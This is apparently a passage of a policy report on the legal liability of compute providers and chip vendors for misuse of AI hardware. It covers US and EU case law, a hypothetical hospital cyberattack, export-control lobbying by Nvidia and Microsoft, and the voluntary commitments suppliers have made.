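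Neither ruling gives chip vendors general immunity. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting only because a 2005 statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, blocks most ordinary negligence suits against gun makers. Congress has passed no similar law for chips. State courts can also define aiding and abetting more broadly than federal courts do. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* highlights Justice Jackson's warning, in a separate opinion in *Taamneh*, that the ruling's general principles might not carry over to other contexts.

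### Cox v. Sony and specific warnings

The Supreme Court has limited secondary liability even more strictly in copyright law. On 25 March 2026 it ruled for the internet company Cox Communications, which had faced a $1 billion jury award because its customers shared pirated music. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) reports that over two years Cox cut off only 32 customers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

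All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven held that a service provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no significant lawful use. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. Less than two weeks later, the Court vacated a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas internet provider, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026).

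If other areas of law followed this rule, the victims' aiding-and-abetting claim against the compute provider would fail even if someone had read the clinic's email. Other areas might not follow it, because the majority relied on the history of copyright and patent law. In trademark law, a supplier can still be liable if it keeps supplying someone it has reason to know is infringing, although Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge that standard. He also criticises the majority for treating a service like a product, because a manufacturer loses contact with its customers after the sale, while a service provider can stop serving a customer once it learns of the misuse.

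Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, reached the same result, but her reasoning would put compute providers at greater risk of liability. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, but found that Cox did not know which person was infringing, since a household, a hospital or a university may share one connection. A compute provider often does know which customer is responsible. In the clinic's case, one account had rented the attacker's whole server, and the clinic's logs pointed to that server.

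Lower courts have since found some limits to *Cox*. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. A federal judge in California let his claims proceed, noting that Cox itself had at least tried to discourage infringement. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors alleged that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. Nvidia replied that its software toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge let the claim proceed because it targeted the scripts, not the toolkit. Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that both judges had to assume the allegations were true.

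The judge in the Nvidia case dismissed a separate claim of vicarious infringement, though the plaintiffs could try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). Vicarious liability applies to someone who can supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The appeals court in *Cox* had rejected it because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did. Compute providers usually charge by the hour, so they earn more from a longer attack, but they earn just as much from a lawful job of the same length at the same price.

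*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) illustrates encouragement. Two companies promoted file-sharing software as a way to get copyrighted music, and the Supreme Court held that they could be liable although the software also had lawful uses. Together, the cases suggest how a supplier's conduct affects its risk:

| What the supplier does | Risk of secondary liability | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Serves everyone on the same terms | Low | *Taamneh* |
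| Knows that some unidentified buyers are criminals | Low | *Smith & Wesson* |
| Ignores a detailed complaint about one server | Uncertain | *Grecco* |
| Offers discounts to a customer after an official warning | High | *Direct Sales* |
| Supplies a tool whose only use is unlawful | High | *Nazemian* |
| Advertises servers for attacks | High | *Grokster* |

The compute provider in the hospital case belongs in the third row. Victims of the attack would do better to sue for negligence, because they would not have to prove that the provider wanted the attack to succeed.

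### Chip vendors and harm abroad

Foreign victims have lost one way of suing American vendors, even those accused of building technology to order. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong movement alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped China find and persecute them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in June. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) explains that federal courts may no longer create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, an eighteenth-century law on wrongs against foreigners, and that victims cannot use the federal torture statute against those who only aided the torturer.

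Plaintiffs can still sue under state tort law. Curriden (2025) reports that Ukrainian plaintiffs filed five suits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser over chips in Russian drones and missiles. One suit concerns an attack on a children's hospital. The plaintiffs say the companies sold to third parties that they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so these suits test whether a chip vendor can be liable without intending to help.

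The suits moved to federal court, where the companies asked the judge to dismiss them. At a hearing in May 2026, the lawyers also argued over whether the plaintiffs had sued too late, and the judge promised a ruling within weeks (Curriden, 2026). A dismissal for lateness would leave the vendors' duty undecided. TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine* reports that in August, Ukrainian civilians brought a similar case in New York against Ubiquiti, whose wireless equipment they say Russian drone units used.

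These claims give vendors another reason to keep good export records. Evidence that a vendor ignored the warning signs BIS has published could help a victim prove carelessness, but the victim would still have to trace the harm to that vendor's chips.

### Whether Section 230 applies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects providers of interactive computer services from claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of someone else's information. A cloud company can qualify, and the protection does not depend on whether the company knew about the material. The Supreme Court declined to clarify the scope of Section 230 in 2023 (Paul, Weiss, 2023).

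In the hospital case, the provider would argue that the attack consisted of information sent by its customer. The family would answer that its complaint is about the provider leaving a server running after a warning, much as a landlord might leave a dangerous tenant in place, and not about anything the provider published. The family probably has the better argument, because several courts have refused to apply Section 230 where a company could meet its duty without editing or removing published content. The provider would have a stronger case if the attacker had used the server to host a website of stolen patient records, since a claim over that website would be about published information.

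A chip vendor that only sells hardware can hardly use Section 230, as it does not provide the service.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its rules on defective products to cover software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so older products remain under a 1985 directive. Member states must write the new directive into national law. Victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but they do not need to prove carelessness.

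The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so the patient's family could claim under it but the hospital could not. Software counts as a product however the customer receives it, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* (2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered. Services are not products, but a digital service can count as a component if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the product's maker authorised or arranged its connection to the product.

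| Supplier | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Chip vendor or server maker | Liable if its own product is defective, or if it supplied a defective component that makes another product defective |
| EU importer of a foreign vendor's chips | Can be liable alongside the vendor |
| Compute provider renting raw capacity | Usually outside the directive, unless its service is part of someone's product |
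| Compute provider selling its own AI software | Liable as a manufacturer |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Covered if it supplies the model commercially; excluded if the model is free, open-source and non-commercial |

The attacker's server is not a component of any product that injured the patient, so the directive would not apply to the provider. Suppose instead that a heart monitor depends on a cloud service to raise the alarm, and a software defect makes the service fail. If the monitor's maker built the service into the product, the family could claim against the cloud company as well as the maker.

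In the hospital attack, the family may have its best claim against the company that made the hospital's software. Under the directive, poor cybersecurity can be a defect, and the maker's liability is not reduced because an attacker exploited the flaw. The maker would point out that it had issued an update, but it might still be liable for having sold the software with the flaw. The family cannot see the company's logs, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

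The model's developer is a less likely target. The directive excludes non-commercial open-source software. The attacker had also changed the model, and under the directive someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become its manufacturer. Whether a bare file of weights is software is also debatable. Under the Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, information is not a product.

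National law still governs claims that depend on fault. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Hosting exemptions in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts, including cloud companies, from liability for information that customers store with them, but unlike Section 230, it makes the exemption depend on what the host knows. The host must not know of illegal activity and, where a victim claims damages, must not be aware of facts that make the activity apparent. If it learns of the activity, it must act quickly to keep the exemption.

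A precise notice can count as knowledge under the Digital Services Act. Even if the Act's exemption covers running an attack, a provider in Frankfurt that left the clinic's email unread would therefore probably struggle to rely on it. Losing the exemption would not by itself make the provider liable, because the family would still have to prove a claim under German law.

In American copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act similarly protects hosts that remove infringing material after notice and have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. It covers only copyright claims, so it would not protect the compute provider from claims by the hospital or the patient's family.

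### Proposals and the cheapest way to prevent harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the hospital case, the candidates are:

| Party | Precaution | Cost and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Install the security update | Usually cheap; closes that flaw to every attacker |
| Compute provider | Read the clinic's email and isolate the server | About $500; may stop this attack |
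| Model developer | Test the model's hacking ability before release, and withhold it if necessary | Expensive, but applies to every later user |
| Chip vendor | None that would have stopped this attacker, short of remote control of the chips | Very high |

Strict liability would make developers pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a version of this in 2024, with punitive damages for conduct that risks disasters too large for any company to insure. There is a good rationale for applying strict liability to open models, because the developer decides to release them and nobody can reverse that decision. But a developer may be too small to pay, outside the jurisdiction of the victim's courts, or one of several whose models would have served the attacker equally well. Strict liability could also discourage developers from openly releasing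 models that would do more good than harm.

If suppliers shared liability, victims would have a defendant able to pay. A 2020 European Parliament proposal, which did not become law, would have imposed strict liability on the operators of high-risk AI, including "backend" operators that define a system's features and provide data and essential support. It would have capped compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries from a single operation. It would not have covered an ordinary compute provider, which provides support but does not define the system's features.

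A law that did hold compute providers liable would work partly as insurance. Suppose providers had to pay $1 billion a year for harms done with their machines, and rented out 10 billion chip-hours a year, roughly the output of 1.1 million chips. Each chip-hour would cost 10 cents more, a 5% increase on a price of $2. Honest customers would therefore pay for most of the victims' compensation. The law would prevent few attacks unless providers could identify attackers at reasonable cost, and the gatekeeper theory gives reason to doubt that they can do so for small customers.

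A safe harbour would protect a supplier that had made specified checks. For example, a provider might be immune if it had verified the customer's identity, answered detailed abuse reports within a day and kept its logs for investigators. It would lose immunity if it ignored a complaint like the clinic's. A safe harbour fits Calabresi's test better than general liability does, because it encourages only the cheap precautions.

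A safe harbour attracts companies only if they fear liability without it. Justice Sotomayor warned that *Cox* would make the copyright safe harbour obsolete by removing that fear. Two months later, Google had dropped its safe-harbour defence in a case about advertisements for counterfeit textbooks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). A safe harbour for compute providers would therefore need to be backed by a clear duty to act on complaints. The gun industry's statutory shield is a poor model because it blocks most suits whether or not the manufacturer made any checks.

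### Whether monitoring creates liability

Suppliers worry that looking for misuse will give them the knowledge that makes them liable. Online services once faced a similar risk. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a customer's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A rival that did not moderate had won a similar case four years earlier. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that moderating content would not make a service liable in this way.

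The worry is smaller for aiding and abetting, since *Taamneh* requires more than knowledge. In *Cox*, the company's warnings and suspensions even counted in its favour. Deliberate ignorance is not safe either. Ochoa explains that courts in patent cases treat a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider that never installed a monitoring system has probably not done this, but one that told staff to delete complaints unread might have. The definition of knowledge in export law has a similar effect.

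Monitoring creates a real risk of liability for negligence. If a provider's software had flagged the attacker's server on Wednesday and staff had ignored the alert, the family could argue that the attack was foreseeable. A provider that promises to protect others can also become liable for doing it carelessly, especially if those people relied on the promise. A negligence claim based on an ignored alert depends heavily on how reliable the alert was. If three in four alerts are false, a single alert is weak evidence that a customer is doing anything wrong, but an alert that matches a complaint is much stronger evidence.

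Lawmakers could reduce the conflict without excusing inaction. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts do not lose their exemption from liability merely because they investigate in good faith, but they must still act on illegal activity they find. The Act also bans any general duty to monitor. An American law could add that an automated alert does not count as knowledge until a person has had a reasonable time to check it. Until such a law passes, providers would do well to monitor only what they have staff to review, and to record why they did or did not act.

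### Indemnities, caps and insurance

Contracts determine how suppliers and customers share a loss, but they do not bind anyone who did not sign them. Cloud terms usually require the customer to indemnify the provider, which means repaying it for claims that arise from the customer's use. This indemnity may be worth billions of dollars if the customer is a large developer, but it is worthless if the customer is the attacker.

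Providers also limit what they owe their customers, often to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the attacker rented eight chips for five days at $2 an hour each, the fees were:

8 × $2 × 24 × 5 = $1,920

That would be the most the provider owed the attacker under such a cap. The hospital could still claim $20 million and the family $5 million, because neither agreed to the cap. In the EU, the product liability directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, even one who signed it.

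Liability caps matter more between companies. Suppose a provider's mistake stops a start-up's software from working, and the clinics that use it sue the start-up for $3 million. If the cap is a year's fees and the start-up paid $200,000, it may recover only that amount from the provider and have to bear the other $2.8 million. A frontier developer can negotiate a higher cap, or an exception for gross negligence or security failures.

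Insurance gives victims a better chance of collecting a judgment. If the hospital has a cyber policy, its insurer may pay for the recovery and then sue the provider in the hospital's place. The provider can buy liability cover too, but if its policy were limited to $10 million, it would have to pay the rest of a larger judgment itself. Policies may also exclude the loss. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding claims about generative AI from general liability policies.

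Insurers could also make suppliers more careful by charging less to those that verify customers and answer complaints promptly. This would work best for common losses, for which insurers have data. They have much less basis for pricing a disaster caused by a frontier model, and a judgment after one could exceed both the policy limit and the supplier's assets.

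## Whether and how suppliers should take part in making the rules

Suppliers can in at least six ways influence the duties that governments place on them. Outsiders can track some of these ways much better than others.

| Form | Example | Company's usual role | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on draft rules | Trade bodies on the 2024 proposal for customer checks | Supplier | Nearly everything, because agencies publish the comments |
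| Lobbying | Nvidia against bills on chip exports | Supplier | Spending, subjects and institutions contacted, but not what anyone said |
| Technical advice | Nvidia's private talks with Congress on chip tracking | Supplier | Very little |
| Standards work | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia on chip identity | Supplier | The finished standard and often the drafts |
| Voluntary commitments | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia at the White House in 2023 | Developer | The promise, but seldom whether the company kept it |
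| Sharing information with safety institutes | The same four companies in the US institute's consortium | Mostly developer | Very little |

The role in which suppliers take part matters because the largest ones also build models. The 2023 White House commitments covered testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. OpenAI, which rents its computing, signed the same text as the suppliers. No signatory promised to check who was renting chips. The known testing agreements of the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are also with developers and cover models. No compute provider appears to send it regular data on customers' training runs.

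### What suppliers know that officials may not

In 2015 BIS proposed export controls on "intrusion software" to keep hacking tools away from repressive governments. The proposed wording also covered the technical details that security researchers exchange when they report a flaw. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences for that work, and hundreds of other comments made similar points. The United States renegotiated the international agreement behind the proposal, and BIS issued a narrower rule in 2021. The companies had noticed a problem that the drafters missed, and because they described it in public comments, independent researchers could confirm it.

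A supplier can do the same for the remote access rule. For example, a compute provider could tell BIS that 40 of its customers have parents in D:5 countries, that 12 of them rent more than 12,000,000 TPP and that only three rent more than 60,000,000. BIS could check those figures against billing records, which it could not do with a warning that the rule will destroy American leadership in AI. It could also see from the figures that a threshold five times as high would spare this provider nine licence applications while still covering its three largest customers.

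A regulator can also base a standard on what suppliers already do instead of inventing one. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that proves its identity and checks its firmware, although no law required them to. If the Commerce Department has to write rules on location verification, it could build on a design like this, which several competing companies already understand. The risk is that a standard written by suppliers will require only what they already do.

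### Microsoft's proposal for customer checks

Microsoft asked for regulation of its own cloud business in May 2023, when *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed that governments license the data centres that run the most capable models. Operators would have to meet security standards and know their customers, as banks do. Microsoft called the wider idea "KY3C", short for "know your cloud, customers and content". The proposal came five months before Egan and Heim's paper and eight months before BIS's draft rule.

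The proposal also served Microsoft's interests. A licence that costs $5 million a year to maintain would be a negligible expense for Microsoft but could bankrupt a provider with revenue of $20 million. If developers may run their best models only in licensed data centres, a small provider that can't afford a licence also loses those customers. Independent researchers reached similar conclusions about customer checks, so Microsoft's interest does not make the proposal wrong. But it is a reason to have someone other than a large cloud company set the thresholds.

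Microsoft's later conduct is mixed. It does not seem to have campaigned for BIS's 2024 proposal, which would have written part of Microsoft's idea into law. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's national quotas but keep its security standards for data centres. The request was consistent with the blueprint and also suited Microsoft, which was building data centres in countries with quotas. When Microsoft invested in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, it accepted an assurance agreement worked out with the US and Emirati governments. It also vets applicants for some of its sensitive AI services, such as facial recognition.

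In the 2025 surveillance case, Microsoft knew its customer was a defence ministry but still learned from journalists what the ministry's unit was storing. Microsoft seems to have put its proposal into practice mainly where a government made it a condition of doing business. There is little public sign of the general scheme it recommended for everyone.

### Nvidia and the chip bills

Nvidia probably has more to lose from export controls than any other supplier, and it has publicly opposed several of them. In January 2025 it called the AI Diffusion Rule a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret. Later that year Congress considered the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip vendors offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. According to The Business Times, Nvidia led the lobbying that removed the Act from the annual defence bill, with White House support. Microsoft,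 which buys Nvidia's chips and would have had priority over Chinese customers, supported the Act. Both companies spoke of the national interest while taking the position that served their own business.

In 2026 Congress was considering three other bills: the Chip Security Act (first introduced in May 2025), the AI Overwatch Act, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, describes significant opposition to all three in the technology industry. The version of the AI Overwatch Act it describes would have banned sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwells to countries of concern for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies were lobbying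 the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run an effort costing nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. That sum is small compared with the sales at stake. It is hard to tell how much of it was Nvidia's own spending, because Teter also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. Nvidia's federal filings showed about $640,000 for 2024 and several times as much for 2025.

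Teter's two jobs are a bigger concern than the sum spent on lobbying. He oversees Nvidia's government affairs team, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also named Teter as the person with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*. If that is accurate, the same executive was responsible for telling the sales team when to stop and for asking Washington to let it sell more. Nvidia is now recruiting a chief compliance officer, who could separate those jobs, provided the general counsel cannot overrule that officer.

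A senior Commerce official also asked Teter to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), which draws on the transcript of an interview Teter gave House investigators under oath on 2 December, reports that he sent a draft to prospective buyers and put their edits into a proposal for Washington. The people whom the conditions were supposed to restrain therefore helped to write them, and the public learned of it only through a congressional investigation. This went further than asking a vendor what terms its customers could meet, which is sensible. It is unclear how much of the proposal reached the rule of January 2026. Teter also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s it had shipped ended up.

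### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia announced its tracking programme for overseas cloud companies on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due at the Senate Banking Committee (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The Next Web reports that Huang had turned down a public hearing in June and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead. He had been more willing to talk in private. Fortune (2025) reports that he met President Trump and, separately, the committee's Republican members behind closed doors in December 2025. He also sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers (crypto.news).

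In his written testimony for the 3 December hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". He also said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling on its own. He said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

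Under questioning, he went further and told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Congress was then considering the first version of the Chip Security Act, so that statement was directly relevant to whether the law was needed.

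Asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang said their users are "not my customers" and that knowing them is a real problem. Most chip vendors have the same problem. This weakens the case for replacing duties on compute providers with voluntary checks by vendors, because compute providers do know the account holder. Huang added that some customers and countries might not accept Nvidia's tracking software. That is an argument for requiring tracking by law, since buyers could not then avoid it by choosing AMD.

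Several senators did not trust Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's answers, and one told him he did not believe a word of them. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Huang could not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling. By 9 December, a federal indictment alleged that Megaspeed had helped divert chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

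The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress seemed to be deciding that they cannot. Six days after the hearing, all three bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill, so if Nvidia hoped its programme would prevent legislation, it failed. The programme may still be useful, and Nvidia has changed its public position. IANS reports that, in the announcement, Nvidia expressed confidence in Congress to set limits on which chips, and how many, can go to countries of concern.

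### A rule that BIS did not write

Leaving suppliers out also has drawbacks. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on its remote access rule and wrote the text. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan that he had never seen such a thing, but his remark is stronger evidence that the process was unusual than that the drafters lacked expertise. The Treasury has run sanctions for decades and knows a good deal about tracing owners through shell companies, which the rule requires.

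The government has less reason to know how data centres work, and two of the rule's weak points concern exactly that: it is unclear whether unrelated tenants' computing should be added together, and providers can hardly check whether the exemption for recommender systems applies. An engineer at any large cloud company could quickly have raised both problems. Nobody outside the government can tell whether one did, or who asked for the exemption.

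BIS's announcement gives no reason for the arrangement. The White House may have wanted a drafter further from Nvidia, though this is a guess. CBS News' sources said that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including the Commerce Secretary. But the White House was not distant from Nvidia either. Huang resigned in November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Mollman and Feldman report that President Trump called him twice while he was out of office, and that the vice president offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

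It made sense not to publish a draft for comment, because buyers in Malaysia or Thailand would have rushed to import chips before the rule took effect. Partly for this reason, export rules are largely exempt from the usual American requirement of prior public comment. The drawback is that rules can take effect before the public has a chance to point out mistakes. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers stopped taking part in some standards meetings that Huawei's engineers attended, because nobody was sure whether a technical discussion needed a licence. BIS took 13 months to issue a fix, and meanwhile Huawei could help set international standards with fewer Americans taking part.

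BIS could have consulted industry without publishing a draft. Its technical advisory committees include industry members and can meet in closed session. A small group of engineers bound to secrecy could have tested the wording without alerting importers in South-East Asia, though members employed by a supplier would still have had an interest in the result.

### Open contacts and independent tests

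A better arrangement would let suppliers give officials facts while making it harder for them to bargain in private. The Federal Communications Commission does something like this in many of its proceedings, where anyone who lobbies an official in person must file a public summary within two business days. Ordinary lobbying reports name the agencies a company contacted and the subjects discussed, but not the individual officials or what the company asked for. Under a rule like the commission's, the public could have read a summary of Teter's proposal soon after he made it.

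Disclosure might make people less candid. If officials had been required to publish a log of such talks, Nvidia's staff might never have made the private admission about chip tracking that Representative Foster describes. Officials should therefore stop depending on what suppliers are willing to say. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology was available, but interviews cannot establish how accurate it is. A government laboratory could measure this by obtaining chips from Nvidia, AMD and others, placing them in data centres whose locations it keeps from the testers, and publishing how often each method identifies the correct country. These tests would also meet the objection of trade bodies that want proof from worldwide use before any mandate.

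Voluntary programmes let the company choose what to reveal, and mandatory reports would make up for this weakness. A vendor could have to report how many chips it sold abroad, how many it has located in the past month, how many it cannot account for and how many orders it refused. A low number of missing chips is reassuring only if the vendor has looked for most of the chips it sold. Customers' names could stay confidential.

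Public comment works best before a rule takes effect. When secrecy is necessary, the agency could issue the rule first and commit to answering comments by a fixed date, before the deadlines that cost the most to meet. Officials should also seek out companies that have no lobbyists. Relative to its size, a Malaysian cloud company with 30 employees has as much at stake in the new licence requirement as Nvidia does, but it is far less likely to send a lawyer to Washington.

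### Whether suppliers kept their voluntary commitments

Most of the evidence concerns developers. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using only what each had disclosed. The companies averaged roughly half the available points. They did worst on protecting model weights, the commitment closest to a compute provider's own work, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company published no evidence of keeping its promise, and some of the 11 may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. But regulators have little reason to hold back from regulating if nobody outside a company can check whether it keeps its promise.

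Companies have a better record on promises to publish something. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and Nvidia joined later. All four had published a document by early 2025. But they were again acting as developers rather than as suppliers. Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it when doing so delays a release.

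There is almost no evidence on whether suppliers keep their commitments about supplying computing. Nvidia's compulsory tracking was only days old at the time of the hearing. Microsoft appears never to have published how many cloud customers it has checked or turned away. The best available evidence that a supplier enforces its own terms is probably Microsoft's withdrawal of services from the Israeli unit, which followed press reports and employee protests. Publicity can evidently make a supplier keep its commitments, but training runs seldom attract publicity.

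### Responsibilities where no law applies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a standard for companies that applies even where there is no legislation. They are not binding, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all refer to them in their human rights policies. Under them, a company should look for harm to people in its own operations and among its business partners, act on what it finds, track the results and report them.

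A company's responsibilities depend on its connection to the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help to put things right. If its products or services are only linked to harm caused by a customer, it should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce that harm. If its influence is too weak, it should try to increase it, perhaps by acting with other suppliers, and consider ending the relationship. It should weigh how severe the harm is and whether leaving would hurt other people.

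By this standard, a compute provider is at first only linked to the harm when an attacker uses its server against a hospital. If it then receives a detailed complaint and leaves the server running, it is arguably contributing to the harm. A chip vendor whose products reach a secret police force through two distributors has little influence over the police, but it can refuse to supply its distributor and can write resale limits into its contracts. Neither company's responsibility depends on whether a court would hold it liable.

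The Principles offer little guidance on which country should have the most computing power, the main concern of US export controls. They do cover an American developer whose model endangers people, which export controls do not. But they rely on a company being able to find out about the harm, and a provider that cannot read its customers' data will often fail to find out. The EU's due diligence law makes parts of the Principles binding on the largest companies, though it mostly leaves out what customers do with a product or service.

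The official commentary on the Principles also asks companies to keep their lobbying consistent with their responsibility to respect human rights. A vendor may oppose a tracking bill because it believes the bill would expose customers to surveillance or would not work. It should then publish its evidence and propose another way to find diverted chips. A vendor would have difficulty meeting the commentary's standard if it told legislators in private that tracking is feasible while its trade association disputed this in public.
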